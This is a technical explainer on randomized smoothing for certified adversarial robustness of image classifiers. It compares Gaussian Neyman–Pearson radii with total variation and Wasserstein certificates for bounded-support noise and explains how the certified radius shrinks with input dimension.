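# Dimension limits on certified robustness when Wasserstein or total variation distance replaces Gaussian analysis

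## How added noise certifies a classifier

Randomized smoothing is a way to prove that small alterations to an input cannot change a classifier's answer. The classifier labels many copies of the input, each with different random noise added, and the most frequent label becomes the answer. If that label is frequent enough, a short calculation gives a distance within which no alteration can change the answer. Researchers use the method mainly on image classifiers, which are easy to fool and too large for most other kinds of proof. For many kinds of noise and alteration, the provable distance shrinks as the number of input coordinates grows, a weakness known as the curse of dimensionality.

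### Attacks, defences and certificates

An image classifier can do very well on ordinary test photographs and still fail on one that someone has deliberately altered. An attacker searches near an input x for a point x + δ where the classifier errs. The change δ, called an adversarial perturbation, is often so small that a person sees no difference between x and x + δ.

An empirical defence makes known attacks fail. The most successful one, adversarial training, generates attacks while the network is learning and adds them to the training set with the right labels. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that surviving an attack shows only that this attack did not work, and that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had survived weaker ones.

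A certificate is a proof, for a particular input, that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the answer. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, describe such certificates as sound but not complete, meaning that a certified answer is safe but an uncertified one may also be safe. The curse of dimensionality shrinks the radius that can be proved safe, but because certificates are incomplete, this need not mean that larger images are easier to attack.

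Most certification methods use the network's internal structure. Some track a set of possible inputs through the network layer by layer, and others bound how fast the output can change as the input changes. In 2019 the exact versions were limited to networks of about 100,000 activations, and no method of this kind had scaled to ImageNet, the standard benchmark of full-size photographs in 1,000 categories. Smoothing had scaled to ImageNet because it uses only the labels the network outputs.

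The network that supplies those labels is the base classifier f. Given an input x with d coordinates, the method repeatedly draws noise ε from a chosen smoothing distribution and records the label f(x + ε). The smoothed classifier g returns the label that f gives most often. The certificate applies only to g, and f may remain as fragile as before. But f still has to handle noisy inputs, so Cohen and colleagues train it on noisy images. At moderate noise levels, the distributions of clean and noisy images barely overlap, so a network trained only on clean images may not label noisy ones correctly.

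### Three ways to measure a perturbation

The meaning of "up to a stated size" depends on how size is measured. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all coordinates, the ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length of the change, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate.

A standard attack in computer vision changes every colour value in an image by 8 of its 255 intensity levels. If the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1, the ℓ∞ size of this perturbation is 8/255, or about 0.031, whatever the size of the image. Its ℓ2 size is 1.74 in a 32 by 32 colour image, where d = 3,072, and 12.2 in a 224 by 224 one, where d = 150,528. Its ℓ1 size rises from 96 to about 4,700. So an attack that looks equally faint in both images has an ℓ2 size seven times as large in the larger one.

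The same geometry determines how much the certified radius shrinks when an ℓ2 guarantee is converted into an ℓ∞ guarantee. The perturbations of ℓ∞ size at most r form a cube of half-width r, whose farthest points from the centre are its corners. Every coordinate of a corner is r or −r, so its Euclidean length is √(d·r²) = r√d. A proof that covers all perturbations of ℓ2 length up to R therefore covers the whole cube only if r√d ≤ R, or r ≤ R/√d. The divisor √d is about 55 for the small image and 388 for the large one.

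*Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) converts a certified ℓ2 radius R to an ℓp radius for any p ≥ 2 by dividing R by d^(1/2 − 1/p), where d is the input dimension. At p = 2 the exponent is zero, so the radius stays R. It also stays R for 1 ≤ p < 2, because the ℓp ball of radius R lies inside the ℓ2 ball of radius R.

### Why the proof compares the noise with a shifted copy of itself

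When the attacker replaces x with x + δ, the vote is over the values of f(x + δ + ε). The base classifier f still assigns the same labels to the same regions of input space, but the distribution of sample points shifts by δ. Certification therefore requires bounding how much probability a fixed region can gain or lose under that shift.

The probability of a known region after a shift can be calculated directly, but nobody can write down the regions of a large neural network, so the proof has to hold for every region with the right starting probability. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) defines a growth function for this purpose. For a smoothing distribution q, a starting probability p and a shift v, the function gives the largest probability that any region of initial probability p can have after q shifts by v.

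Let p_A be the top-class probability, the chance that f returns the winning label on a noisy copy of x. The other labels have a combined probability of 1 − p_A. If the growth function maps 1 − p_A to a value below one half for every shift the attacker may use, the winning label keeps its majority and the prediction does not change.

The certificate depends on the base classifier only through p_A. The rest of the calculation compares two probability distributions, the noise and the noise shifted by δ. If they are hard to tell apart, no region can have much more probability under the shifted noise than under the original. Using only p_A from the classifier lets the method work for any network, but it is also the source of most of the argument over the method's limits.

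### The Gaussian radius

Cohen and colleagues solved the comparison exactly for Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate and no correlation between coordinates. Write p_B for the probability of the runner-up label, and Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, so that Φ⁻¹(p) is the point with a share p of the curve to its left. Then the answer of g stays the same for every perturbation of ℓ2 length less than

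R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The proof is easiest with two classes. For a fixed perturbation δ, it finds the worst base classifier, the one that returns label A least often around x + δ among all those that return A with probability p_A around x. The region where a classifier returns A can be divided into tiny cells. Each cell adds some probability under the original noise, which counts towards the required total p_A, and some under the shifted noise, which should be as small as possible. The worst region therefore takes cells in increasing order of the ratio of shifted density to original density, until its probability under the original noise reaches p_A. This is in essence the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about the most powerful test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample.

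For two Gaussians that differ only by a shift, the ratio at a point z is exp(δᵀz/σ² + constant). It depends on z only through δᵀz, the position of z along the direction of the shift. The worst region is therefore a half-space with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and the other d − 1 directions cancel. What is left is a one-dimensional problem: a bell curve of width σ, a cut-off with a share p_A below it, and a shift of length ‖δ‖₂. After the shift, the share below the cut-off is

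Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ),

and this exceeds one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more than two classes the same argument runs twice, once to bound the winner from below and once to bound the runner-up from above, and the two bounds meet at the R given above.

If there are two classes and p_A = 0.99, the certified radius is about 2.33σ, since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. For the worst-case classifier, a shift of length σ lowers the winner's share from 0.99 to 0.91, a shift of 2σ lowers it to 0.63, and a shift of 2.33σ ties the vote. With σ = 0.5, the radius is 1.16 in ℓ2. Dividing this radius by √d gives an ℓ∞ guarantee of about 5 intensity levels for the 32 by 32 image and about three quarters of one level for the 224 by 224 image.

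R is the largest radius that can be certified from p_A and p_B alone. The half-space in the proof is itself a possible base classifier, so for any perturbation longer than R, there is some f with exactly the same p_A and p_B whose smoothed answer changes. The division by √d is also necessary, because the corners of any larger cube lie outside the ℓ2 ball, and for each corner some base classifier fails there. Cohen and colleagues also show that R equals the true distance to the decision boundary when f is a two-class linear classifier. For a real network, which is not linear, the true radius may be larger.

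Raising σ increases the radius R in proportion, but the added noise destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of Cohen and colleagues with σ = 0.25 labelled 67% of test images correctly, and 49% correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 0.5. With σ = 1.0, its accuracy fell to 44%, and it reached a radius of 3.0 on 12% of images. A perturbation of length 1.0 could change a single pixel by 255 levels or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

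### Estimating the vote

No one can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They run 100 noisy copies through f to guess the winning label, then 100,000 fresh copies to count how often f returns it. They use the Clopper–Pearson method, an exact procedure for estimating a proportion, to turn that count into a lower confidence bound on p_A, which replaces p_A in the formula. They set the error rate α at 0.001, so the chance of reporting too large a radius is at most 0.1%.

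Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all n copies receive the same label, the lower bound on p_A is only α^(1/n). With n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, R cannot exceed about 3.8σ, however robust the classifier is. The procedure is slow as well. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Zargarbashi and colleagues use 2,000 passes through the network per input and still consider the amount of computation a serious obstacle to deployment.

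Most implementations set p_B to 1 − p_A instead of estimating it, which treats all the losing labels as one. The resulting radius is valid but can be smaller than necessary. If p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.1, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the shortcut gives 0.25σ. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that the full formula can certify an input even when p_A is below one half, where the shortcut certifies nothing. However, the full formula requires confidence bounds that hold for several labels at once, and the simplest way to get them is to divide the permitted error among all the classes, of which ImageNet has a thousand.

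### Two distances between distributions

The Gaussian proof works because the density ratio has a convenient form. For other noise, the worst region can be hard to find, and one alternative is to summarise the difference between the noise distribution and its shifted copy in a single number.

Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. If noise spread evenly from −1 to 1 is shifted by 0.2, the copy covers −0.8 to 1.2. The original gives the strip from −1 to −0.8 probability 0.1, and the copy gives it zero. No event has a larger difference, so the TV is 0.1. In general, as Kumar and colleagues calculate, shifting uniform noise on [−b, b] by ε gives a TV of ε/(2b). A shift cannot change any label's share of the vote by more than the TV, so the TV already provides a crude certificate. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020)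 prove a converse in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify $\ell_\infty$ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. If a smoothing distribution protects every base classifier whose top label leads the runner-up by more than some value, then the TV between the noise and each permitted shift of it cannot exceed that value.

Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other. In the same example, one can slide all the mass to the right by 0.2, so the average distance is 0.2. One can also leave the overlap in place and move the strip at the left end, a tenth of the mass, a distance of 2 to the right end, which gives the same average. No plan has a smaller average, because the mean has to rise by 0.2.

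The two distances behave differently. If the noise is spread over −10 to 10, the same shift has a TV of 0.01, but the Wasserstein distance is still 0.2. If the narrow noise is shifted by 5, the original and the copy no longer overlap, so TV is 1, the most it can be, and the Wasserstein distance is 5.

The robustness literature uses Wasserstein and total variation distances in several ways. *Certified Adversarial Robustness Under the Bounded Support Set* (Kou, Zheng and Wang, 2022) uses them to compare the smoothing distribution with its shifted copy and so obtain certificates for noise confined to a fixed region. The attacker's perturbation is still measured in an ordinary ℓp norm. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) defines the attack itself by the Wasserstein distance between two images, which treats pixel intensities as mass and measures how far the attacker has moved it.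 Other machine learning work measures the distance between two data distributions, such as the images a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A guarantee then concerns average error over a population rather than the answer for one input. The dispute over dimension is chiefly about distances between noise distributions.

### Where the dimension enters

The Gaussian formula contains σ, p_A and p_B but not the dimension d, so any curse of dimensionality must come from somewhere else.

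Dimension can weaken a certificate through the choice of norm, since converting an ℓ2 radius to ℓ∞ divides it by √d, and through the shape of the noise. Kumar and colleagues extend their uniform example to a cube in d dimensions, where a shift of ε in every coordinate leaves only (1 − ε/(2b))^d of the overlap. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, each coordinate reduces the overlap by half a percent. Over 3,072 coordinates the overlap falls to about two parts in ten million, so the TV is practically 1 and gives no useful bound on the vote. Gaussian noise with the same variance per coordinate has a TV of only about 0.37 under that shift, because its TV depends only on the Euclidean length of the shift. Dimension can also affect p_A, which depends on how well f classifies inputs under noise of a given strength. Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate a larger σ, which would help the defender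 even though d does not appear in the formula for the Gaussian radius.

Researchers disagree about whether this limit is inherent to smoothing. The impossibility theorems of Kumar and colleagues, Blum and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues support the view that it is, since for ℓp perturbations with p above 2 the limit persists across very broad classes of noise. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) attributes the limit to certificates that use too little information about the base classifier, and Delattre and colleagues obtain larger radii by adding a bound on how fast that classifier's output can change. Others hold that moving the problem to another space can avoid the limit or at least weaken it, and both *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) and *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized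 Smoothing* (2024) smooth in a space with fewer dimensions than the image.

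## Certificates built on Wasserstein and total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues could solve the Gaussian case exactly because Gaussian noise has a positive density everywhere, so the ratio between the shifted and original densities is always finite. Bounded-support noise, which is confined to a fixed region such as a cube or a ball, lacks this property because a shifted copy covers some points that the original doesn't and misses others that the original covers. The certificates that Kou and colleagues built for such noise show fairly directly how changing the distance affects the dependence on dimension.

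### Replacing the shifted noise by a larger set

Kou and colleagues start from a framework that Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2020. In this framework, a base classifier f assigns each input the label +1 or −1. If the smoothed classifier returns +1 at x, the defender wants to know the lowest probability with which f can return +1 on noisy copies of any point x′ within distance ε of x.

The set of shifted distributions is hard to search, partly because it is not convex, since a mixture of two shifted copies is not itself a shifted copy. The 2020 framework replaces it with a larger convex set containing every distribution ν whose f-divergence from the original noise is below some threshold. If the threshold is high enough to include every permitted shift, the minimum over the larger set cannot exceed the true minimum, so the certificate stays valid. This step, called a relaxation, makes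 the optimisation manageable, but the certificate must also hold for distributions that no attacker could produce.

An f-divergence has the form

D(p‖q) = ∫ q(z) φ(p(z)/q(z)) dz,

where p and q are the two densities and φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. (The f in the name refers to this function, written φ here to keep it apart from the classifier.) Different choices of φ give different members of the family, among them the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which averages the logarithm of the density ratio.

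Let p be uniform on a region K and let q be the same density shifted by v. At any point inside K but outside the shifted region, p is positive and q is zero, so the ratio p/q requires division by zero. For example, if noise on [−1, 1] moves right by 0.2, this happens between −1 and −0.8. The KL divergence is therefore infinite for any nonzero shift. A threshold that includes the shifted copy must also be infinite, so it includes every distribution and nothing can be certified.

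Kou and colleagues avoid the ratio by using two distances that depend only on the difference p − q. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Find a number δ such that every permitted shift of the noise lies within Wasserstein distance δ of the original.
2. Find a number ξ such that every permitted shift lies within total variation distance ξ of the original.
3. Minimise the average of f over all distributions that satisfy both limits, and certify the input if the minimum is not negative.

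Blum and colleagues had already used the second step without the first in 2020. They looked for the smallest TV ball that contains a given ℓp ball of perturbations and derived the certificate from its size.

To solve the third step, Kou and colleagues pass to the Lagrangian dual, which turns a minimisation under constraints into a maximisation over the prices of breaking them. Their dual function is

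L(λ) = E[f(X)] − 2ξ − λC, with λ ≥ 0,

where X is a noisy copy of x and C is a constant. The factor 2 is there because a unit of probability that moves from label +1 to label −1 lowers the average of f by 2. The term λC can only reduce the total, so the maximum is at λ = 0, and the bound becomes E[f(X)] − 2ξ. The Wasserstein radius δ does not appear in it. A method with two distances in its design ends up as a TV certificate.

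### Why the Wasserstein term drops out

Dimension has no effect on the Wasserstein distance between noise and a shifted copy of it, so this distance at first seems the more promising of the two. The argument from the mean that gave 0.2 in the one-dimensional example applies to any noise with a finite mean, so a shift by v gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly ‖v‖, whether there are 3 dimensions or 150,528.

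The distance does not depend on the noise, so a certificate based on it alone would be the same with almost no noise as with a great deal.

The Wasserstein distance could still be useful if f changed gradually. Kou and colleagues define it as the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over all functions with slope at most 1. If f has slope at most L, its average can therefore change by at most L‖v‖. A classifier that returns labels has no such L because it jumps from +1 to −1 at its decision boundary.

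Suppose an extreme classifier f returns −1 only on thin parallel strips, spaced 0.001 apart, that take up 1% of the space. Then p_A is about 0.99, yet every point lies within 0.0005 of a strip. To tie the vote, a distribution needs to move another 49% of the mass onto the strips, over an average distance of less than 0.00025. So a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.00025 contains a distribution that ties the vote. No attacker could produce that distribution by shifting the input, since a shift moves all the mass together and leaves about 1% of it on the strips. The relaxation ignores this, so only the TV bound, which caps the share of mass that can move, still limits the worst case.

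The Wasserstein limit would help for some classifiers. If f returned +1 everywhere within a long distance of x, moving probability mass to a region labelled −1 would require a large Wasserstein distance. Using this would require knowing where the decision boundaries lie, but the only information about f that enters the dual is E[f(X)], which doesn't show where they are. Delattre and colleagues supply some of this information by bounding how fast the base classifier's output changes. The improvement then comes from that bound, though, and part of the guarantee would hold without any noise.

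### Earlier certificates for bounded-support noise

Kou and colleagues present their framework as the first for analysing bounded-support noise both theoretically and experimentally, but this claim is hard to accept as it stands.

Total variation distance is an f-divergence. If φ(t) = ½|t − 1|, the integrand q·φ(p/q) becomes ½|p − q|, which equals p/2 where q is zero. The division by zero rules out KL and some related divergences, but not all f-divergences. *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes the f-divergence framework as an extension of earlier work with total variation.

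Certificates for uniform noise were also published well before 2022. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes guarantees for uniform noise, and Yang and colleagues (2020) used uniform noise to certify ImageNet classifiers against ℓ1 perturbations. In *TSS*, Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) certify classifiers against image transformations such as blur, contrast changes and rotation by adding noise to the transformation's parameters. They analyse several noise distributions, including uniform, and find that exponential noise does better than Gaussian noise for Gaussian blur. Exponential noise takes only positive values, so shifting it produces the same division by zero on one side.

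The new part of Kou and colleagues' work seems to be its systematic coverage of uniform noise on ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and general ℓp balls, each against perturbations in three norms.

### The TV certificate for Gaussian noise

Since a shift cannot lower the winning label's share of the vote by more than the TV, that share is still at least p_A − TV afterwards. With two classes, the answer cannot change as long as

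p_A − TV > 1/2.

The dual of Kou and colleagues gives the same condition, except at an exact tie. With labels +1 and −1, E[f(X)] = p_A − (1 − p_A) = 2p_A − 1, so E[f(X)] − 2ξ ≥ 0 is equivalent to p_A − ξ ≥ 1/2. With more than two classes, the top class's probability can fall by at most the TV distance and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount, so a lead of more than twice the TV distance is enough.

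For Gaussian noise, the event that best separates the original from its shifted copy is a half-space whose boundary lies midway between the two centres. Its probability is Φ(‖v‖/2σ) under one distribution and 1 − Φ(‖v‖/2σ) under the other, so

TV = 2Φ(‖v‖/2σ) − 1.

If p_A = 0.99, the total variation (TV) certificate holds for a TV distance of up to 0.49. Solving 2Φ(r/2σ) − 1 = 0.49 gives r = 1.32σ, while the Neyman–Pearson certificate gives 2.33σ for the same p_A. Neither formula contains the dimension d, so switching to TV removes no curse of dimensionality for Gaussian noise and ℓ2 perturbations, because the Neyman–Pearson certificate already had none. Converting either radius to ℓ∞ still divides it by √d.

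The TV certificate is weaker because it assumes that every region loses as much probability as any region can. For a shift of length σ the TV is 0.38, but only a region that starts with a probability of about 0.69 can lose that much. A region that starts at 0.99 can lose at most 0.08. The gap between the certificates therefore widens as the vote becomes more one-sided. At p_A = 0.6 both give a radius of about 0.25σ. As p_A approaches 1, the Neyman–Pearson radius grows without limit, while the TV radius never exceeds 1.35σ.

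Kou and colleagues report that their framework and the f-divergence framework give the same certification formula for Gaussian noise. The new distances therefore do not enlarge the Gaussian radius, and any gain has to come from the other kinds of noise they allow.

### Uniform noise in a cube

Take noise that is uniform on the cube [−λ, λ]^d. A shift v leaves an overlap between the old cube and the new one, and the overlap is a box whose i-th side has length 2λ − |v_i|. As in the example of Kumar and colleagues, the shared fraction is a product over coordinates, and the TV is whatever remains:

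TV = 1 − ∏(1 − |v_i|/2λ), as long as no |v_i| exceeds 2λ.

At p_A = 0.99, the certificate holds as long as the overlap stays above 0.51. The radius depends on the attacker's best use of the permitted perturbation, which differs between norms.

In ℓ1, the attacker can divide a total change of r among the coordinates. Putting all of it into one coordinate gives an overlap of 1 − r/2λ. Spreading it out leaves a larger overlap, because a product of terms (1 − t_i) is never smaller than 1 minus the sum of the t_i. The worst case is therefore a change to a single coordinate, so the radius is 2λ × 0.49 = 0.98λ in any number of dimensions.

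An ℓ∞ attacker can change every coordinate by r at once. The overlap is then (1 − r/(2λ))^d, which for large d is close to exp(−rd/(2λ)). Setting this equal to 0.51 gives r ≈ 1.35λ/d.

When d is large, the worst ℓ2 perturbation is again one spread evenly across the coordinates. Each coordinate changes by r/√d, so the overlap is close to exp(−r√d/(2λ)) and the certified radius is about 1.35λ/√d.

The table gives these radii for the two image sizes, next to the Neyman–Pearson radii for Gaussian noise with the same variance in each coordinate (σ = λ/√3). All assume p_A = 0.99.

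| Perturbation norm | Cube noise, d = 3,072 | Cube noise, d = 150,528 | Gaussian, d = 3,072 | Gaussian, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 0.98λ | 0.98λ | 1.34λ | 1.34λ |
| ℓ2 | 0.0243λ | 0.00347λ | 1.34λ | 1.34λ |
| ℓ∞ | 0.00044λ | 0.0000089λ | 0.0242λ | 0.0035λ |

Going from the small image to the large one multiplies d by 49. For cube noise this divides the ℓ2 radius by 7 and the ℓ∞ radius by 49.

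Reversing the calculation gives the noise needed to certify against the standard attack of 8 intensity levels. With colour values between 0 and 1 and p_A still at 0.99, cube noise would need a half-width λ of about 72 for the small image and about 3,500 for the large one. No classifier could reach a p_A of 0.99 with noise many times wider than the whole brightness range. Gaussian noise would need a σ of about 0.75 for the small image and 5.2 for the large one, and the larger value is far beyond the levels at which Cohen and colleagues' classifiers lost much of their accuracy.

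In ℓ1, cube noise certifies a larger radius than Gaussian noise of the same variance when p_A is below roughly 0.93. The Gaussian radius in the table is larger only because p_A there is above that value. At p_A = 0.7, cube noise certifies 0.40λ and Gaussian noise certifies 0.30λ.

### Why a sharper proof cannot help

For Gaussian noise at p_A = 0.99, the TV certificate loses almost half the radius that a Neyman–Pearson certificate gives. For uniform noise the two certificates are the same, so using Neyman–Pearson would not lessen the steep decline for cube noise.

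The Neyman–Pearson argument ranks cells by the ratio of shifted density to original density. With uniform noise, wherever the original noise has mass, this ratio is 0 in the part that the shifted noise no longer covers and 1 in the overlap. The part with ratio 0 has original probability equal to the TV. The worst region A contains all of this part, plus enough of the overlap to bring its original probability to p_A. After the shift, the first part has probability 0 and the pieces of overlap keep their original probability, so the probability of A is p_A − TV.

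That region, like the half-space in the Gaussian proof, is itself a possible base classifier, so no larger radius can be proved from p_A alone. The factors of √d and d therefore come from the noise and from using only p_A, not from a poor choice of distance.

### Round supports, pointed supports and the negative theorems

Kou and colleagues apply their framework to uniform noise on ℓ1, ℓ2, ℓ∞ and general ℓp balls, and prove what they call negative certified robustness properties against ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. Accounting for the size of the support largely resolves the apparent conflict between the ℓ1 result and the constant radius of 0.98λ above.

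The overlap calculation also works for other shapes. When a Euclidean ball of radius ρ is shifted by a distance s, the overlap is a pair of caps, and the TV is the probability that the noise component along the shift lies within s/2 of the centre. In many dimensions, this component is close to Gaussian with standard deviation ρ/√d. For an ℓ1 ball of radius ρ shifted by s along one axis, the TV is 1 − (1 − s/(2ρ))^d. The following radii, again for p_A = 0.99, come from these formulas and similar large-d approximations.

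| Support, with radius or half-width ρ | Against ℓ1 | Against ℓ2 | Against ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube (ℓ∞ ball) | 0.98ρ | 1.35ρ/√d | 1.35ρ/d |
| Euclidean (ℓ2) ball | 1.32ρ/√d | 1.32ρ/√d | 1.32ρ/d |
| ℓ1 ball | 1.35ρ/d | about 1.3ρ/d | about 1.3ρ/d^(3/2) |

If ρ is fixed while d grows, the ℓ1 radius falls for two of the three supports. It does not fall for the cube, but even there it can never exceed ρ, however certain the vote. One would expect negative theorems for ℓ1 perturbations from balls of fixed radius.

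However, comparing at a fixed ρ is questionable. In a Euclidean ball of radius 1, the typical noise in a single coordinate is about 1/√d, or 0.018 for the small image and 0.0026 for the large one. In an ℓ1 ball it is even smaller. The certified radius shrinks in these cases because the noise is so weak. Such noise would barely affect the base classifier, so a defender could enlarge the ball.

If instead the standard deviation per coordinate stays at s, a Euclidean ball needs a radius of about s√d, and its certified ℓ2 radius is 1.32s in any dimension, the same as the TV certificate for Gaussian noise. The ℓ1 ball, enlarged in the same way, certifies a constant ℓ1 radius of about 0.95s. For cube noise, the certified ℓ2 radius still falls as 1/√d, because the cube has so many faces that a small diagonal shift moves a large share of its volume outside the original cube. Bounded support alone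 does not cause this decline, since the Euclidean ball is also bounded and its certified radius stays constant. With a round support, boundedness does limit the certified radius to at most 1.35s, whereas the Gaussian radius has no such ceiling.

Against ℓ∞ perturbations, the radius shrinks with dimension even after rescaling, as 1/√d for the Euclidean and ℓ1 balls and as 1/d for the cube.

### The CIFAR-10 experiments

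Kou and colleagues tested their certificates with a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour images. For both uniform and Gaussian noise, increasing the variance meant that fewer images could be certified at small perturbations, but the certificates extended to larger ones. The main difference was that certification stopped altogether at perturbations about 50 times smaller with uniform noise than with Gaussian noise. Kou and colleagues suggest that this may be inherent in the uniform distribution.

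The figure is close to √3,072, or about 55, and the formulas above show when the two should agree. Certification has to stop where the TV reaches one half, since p_A cannot exceed 1. Against ℓ2 perturbations, this happens at 1.35σ for Gaussian noise and at about 1.39λ/√d for cube noise. These cutoffs differ by a factor of 54 if λ = σ, and by a factor of 31 if the two kinds of noise have the same variance. The choice between matching scale parameters and matching variances matters far more for uniform noise in a Euclidean ball, where the factor is 55 if the ball's radius equals σ and about 1 if the variances are equal. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, the factors for cube noise are the same, but against ℓ1 perturbations with λ = σ, certification would stop only slightly earlier with cube noise than with Gaussian noise.

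A factor of 50 therefore fits an experiment in which the size of the support and σ were numerically equal better than one in which the variances were equal. This inference from the formulas ignores sampling error and differences in training. If it is right, √d explains the early cutoff, but part of the effect comes from how the noise levels were matched. For a Euclidean ball, nearly all of the effect would come from the matching, and "inherent" would be too strong a word for it.

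Kou and colleagues also compared their procedure with the f-divergence procedure and found that theirs had a slightly higher certification rate and took about a tenth of the time. It is faster because the dual has a closed-form solution. Once p_A is known, the certificate takes one subtraction and a comparison, which is presumably what they mean by constant computation time, though the base classifier still has to label the noisy copies. If the comparison used Gaussian noise, where the two formulas coincide, the higher certification rate must come from the estimation or the numerical search and not from the distance.

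### Gaussian noise confined to a fixed region

In all the examples so far, the support moves with the input. A cube of noise centred on x becomes a cube centred on x + v, and the certificate loses the probability mass outside the overlap. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, instead study a filter that discards every Gaussian draw outside a fixed region K. K does not move with the input, so the original and shifted distributions have the same support, and their density ratio is finite everywhere on it.

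Khilji and colleagues prove that the Gaussian certificate holds unchanged if K is convex. The formula of Cohen and colleagues then gives a valid ℓ2 radius when p_A and p_B are taken from the retained draws alone and σ is the standard deviation before filtering. The set of valid images, with every colour value between 0 and 1, is a convex cube. Gaussian noise confined to that cube can therefore certify a radius of 2.33σ at p_A = 0.99 in any dimension, while uniform noise in a cube that moves with the input certifies a radius that falls as 1/√d. Both kinds of noise have bounded support, but they differ in whether the support moves and how the density is spread inside it. The theorem does not improve on the Gaussian result, though, and the general conversion from an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius still divides it by √d.

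The Gaussian formula for TV, 2Φ(‖v‖/2σ) − 1, can underestimate the distance when the region is not convex. For an L-shaped region in the plane with σ = 0.15, Khilji and colleagues shift the centre by 0.01 and show that the TV between the two filtered distributions exceeds the formula's value by more than 0.002. This is enough for a two-label classifier to change its answer inside the radius the formula gives. No positive radius holds for every possible region, because for any p_A between one half and 1, some filter puts the decision boundary arbitrarily close to the input.

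A general repair is to count discarded draws in the total, so that p_A becomes the probability that a draw is both retained and given the winning label. The radius is then valid for any fixed region, but often smaller. Bounding the spread of the retained noise can recover some of the lost radius. Khilji and colleagues tested a filter with a non-convex region and σ = 0.25 on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set in the style of CIFAR-10. At an ℓ2 radius of 0.2, they correctly certified 725 images by counting the discarded draws and 892 by bounding the spread. Gaussian smoothing without a filter certified 948.

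## The case that no choice of distance or noise removes the limit

Kou and colleagues changed the distance used to compare noise distributions, but this did not and could not give a larger radius than the Neyman–Pearson certificate for the same noise. Theorems from 2020 and 2021 support the stronger claim that the limit comes from smoothing itself. On this view, no distance can enlarge the best radius that p_A alone allows, and for ℓp attacks with p above 2, that radius must shrink as the dimension d rises unless the noise in each coordinate grows.

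### One ceiling for every distance

The worst region in the Neyman–Pearson argument is a possible base classifier, so no valid proof from p_A alone can give a larger radius. A certificate based on total variation (TV), a Rényi divergence or any other distance can at most match the Neyman–Pearson radius. Any upper bound on that radius therefore applies to all of these certificates.

A theorem from the 2020 f-divergence framework, which Rose and Oprea (2026) restate in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, shows how far each distance falls short. With two classes and p_A = 0.99, the labels have probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 before the attack, and 0.5 each when the vote ties. Labelling a noisy input can only discard information, so the divergence between these two pairs of probabilities cannot exceed the divergence between the original and shifted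 noise. The answer is therefore safe as long as the noise divergence is below the label divergence. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the label divergence is 1.61. Shifting Gaussian noise by r gives a KL divergence of r²/(2σ²), so the certified radius is 1.80σ.

The same calculation for other distances gives these radii:

| Distance | Certified ℓ2 radius, Gaussian noise, p_A = 0.99 |
|---|---|
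| Total variation | 1.32σ |
| Kullback–Leibler | 1.80σ |
| Rényi, best order | 1.91σ |
| Hockey-stick, best order | 2.33σ |
| Neyman–Pearson | 2.33σ |

A Rényi divergence depends on the average of some power of the density ratio, and the best power here is about 1.4. Hockey-stick divergences work differently. For a number β ≥ 0, let H_β be the largest value of

μ(A) − βν(A)

over all events A, where ν is the original noise and μ is the shifted copy. (The standard definition subtracts a constant when β is below 1.) At β = 1 this is the TV. If the losing labels start with a combined probability of 1 − p_A, they can have at most β(1 − p_A) + H_β after the shift.

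At p_A = 0.99 and a shift of 2.33σ, setting β = 15 gives 0.15 + 0.35 = 0.50, which is exactly a tie. Setting β = 1, which is the TV certificate, gives about 0.77, so that certificate fails at a much smaller shift. The best β is the density ratio at the edge of the Neyman–Pearson region, and that region is then the event that attains H_β. With more than two classes, the theorem needs two values of β, one for the winner and one for the runner-up, and it recovers the best possible certificate for any noise. For uniform noise the best value is β = 1, so the TV certificate is exact there.

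The weaker divergences are still useful because they are easier to compute. Rose and Oprea certify models against attackers who tamper with the training data by randomly subsampling the training examples and adding noise to each one. The density ratio for this combination is usually too complicated for the Neyman–Pearson method, whereas the Rényi divergences of the separate parts combine by simple rules. Using these divergences extends smoothing to new problems but cannot enlarge a radius that the Neyman–Pearson method can already compute.

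### Why ℓp guarantees need more noise in higher dimensions

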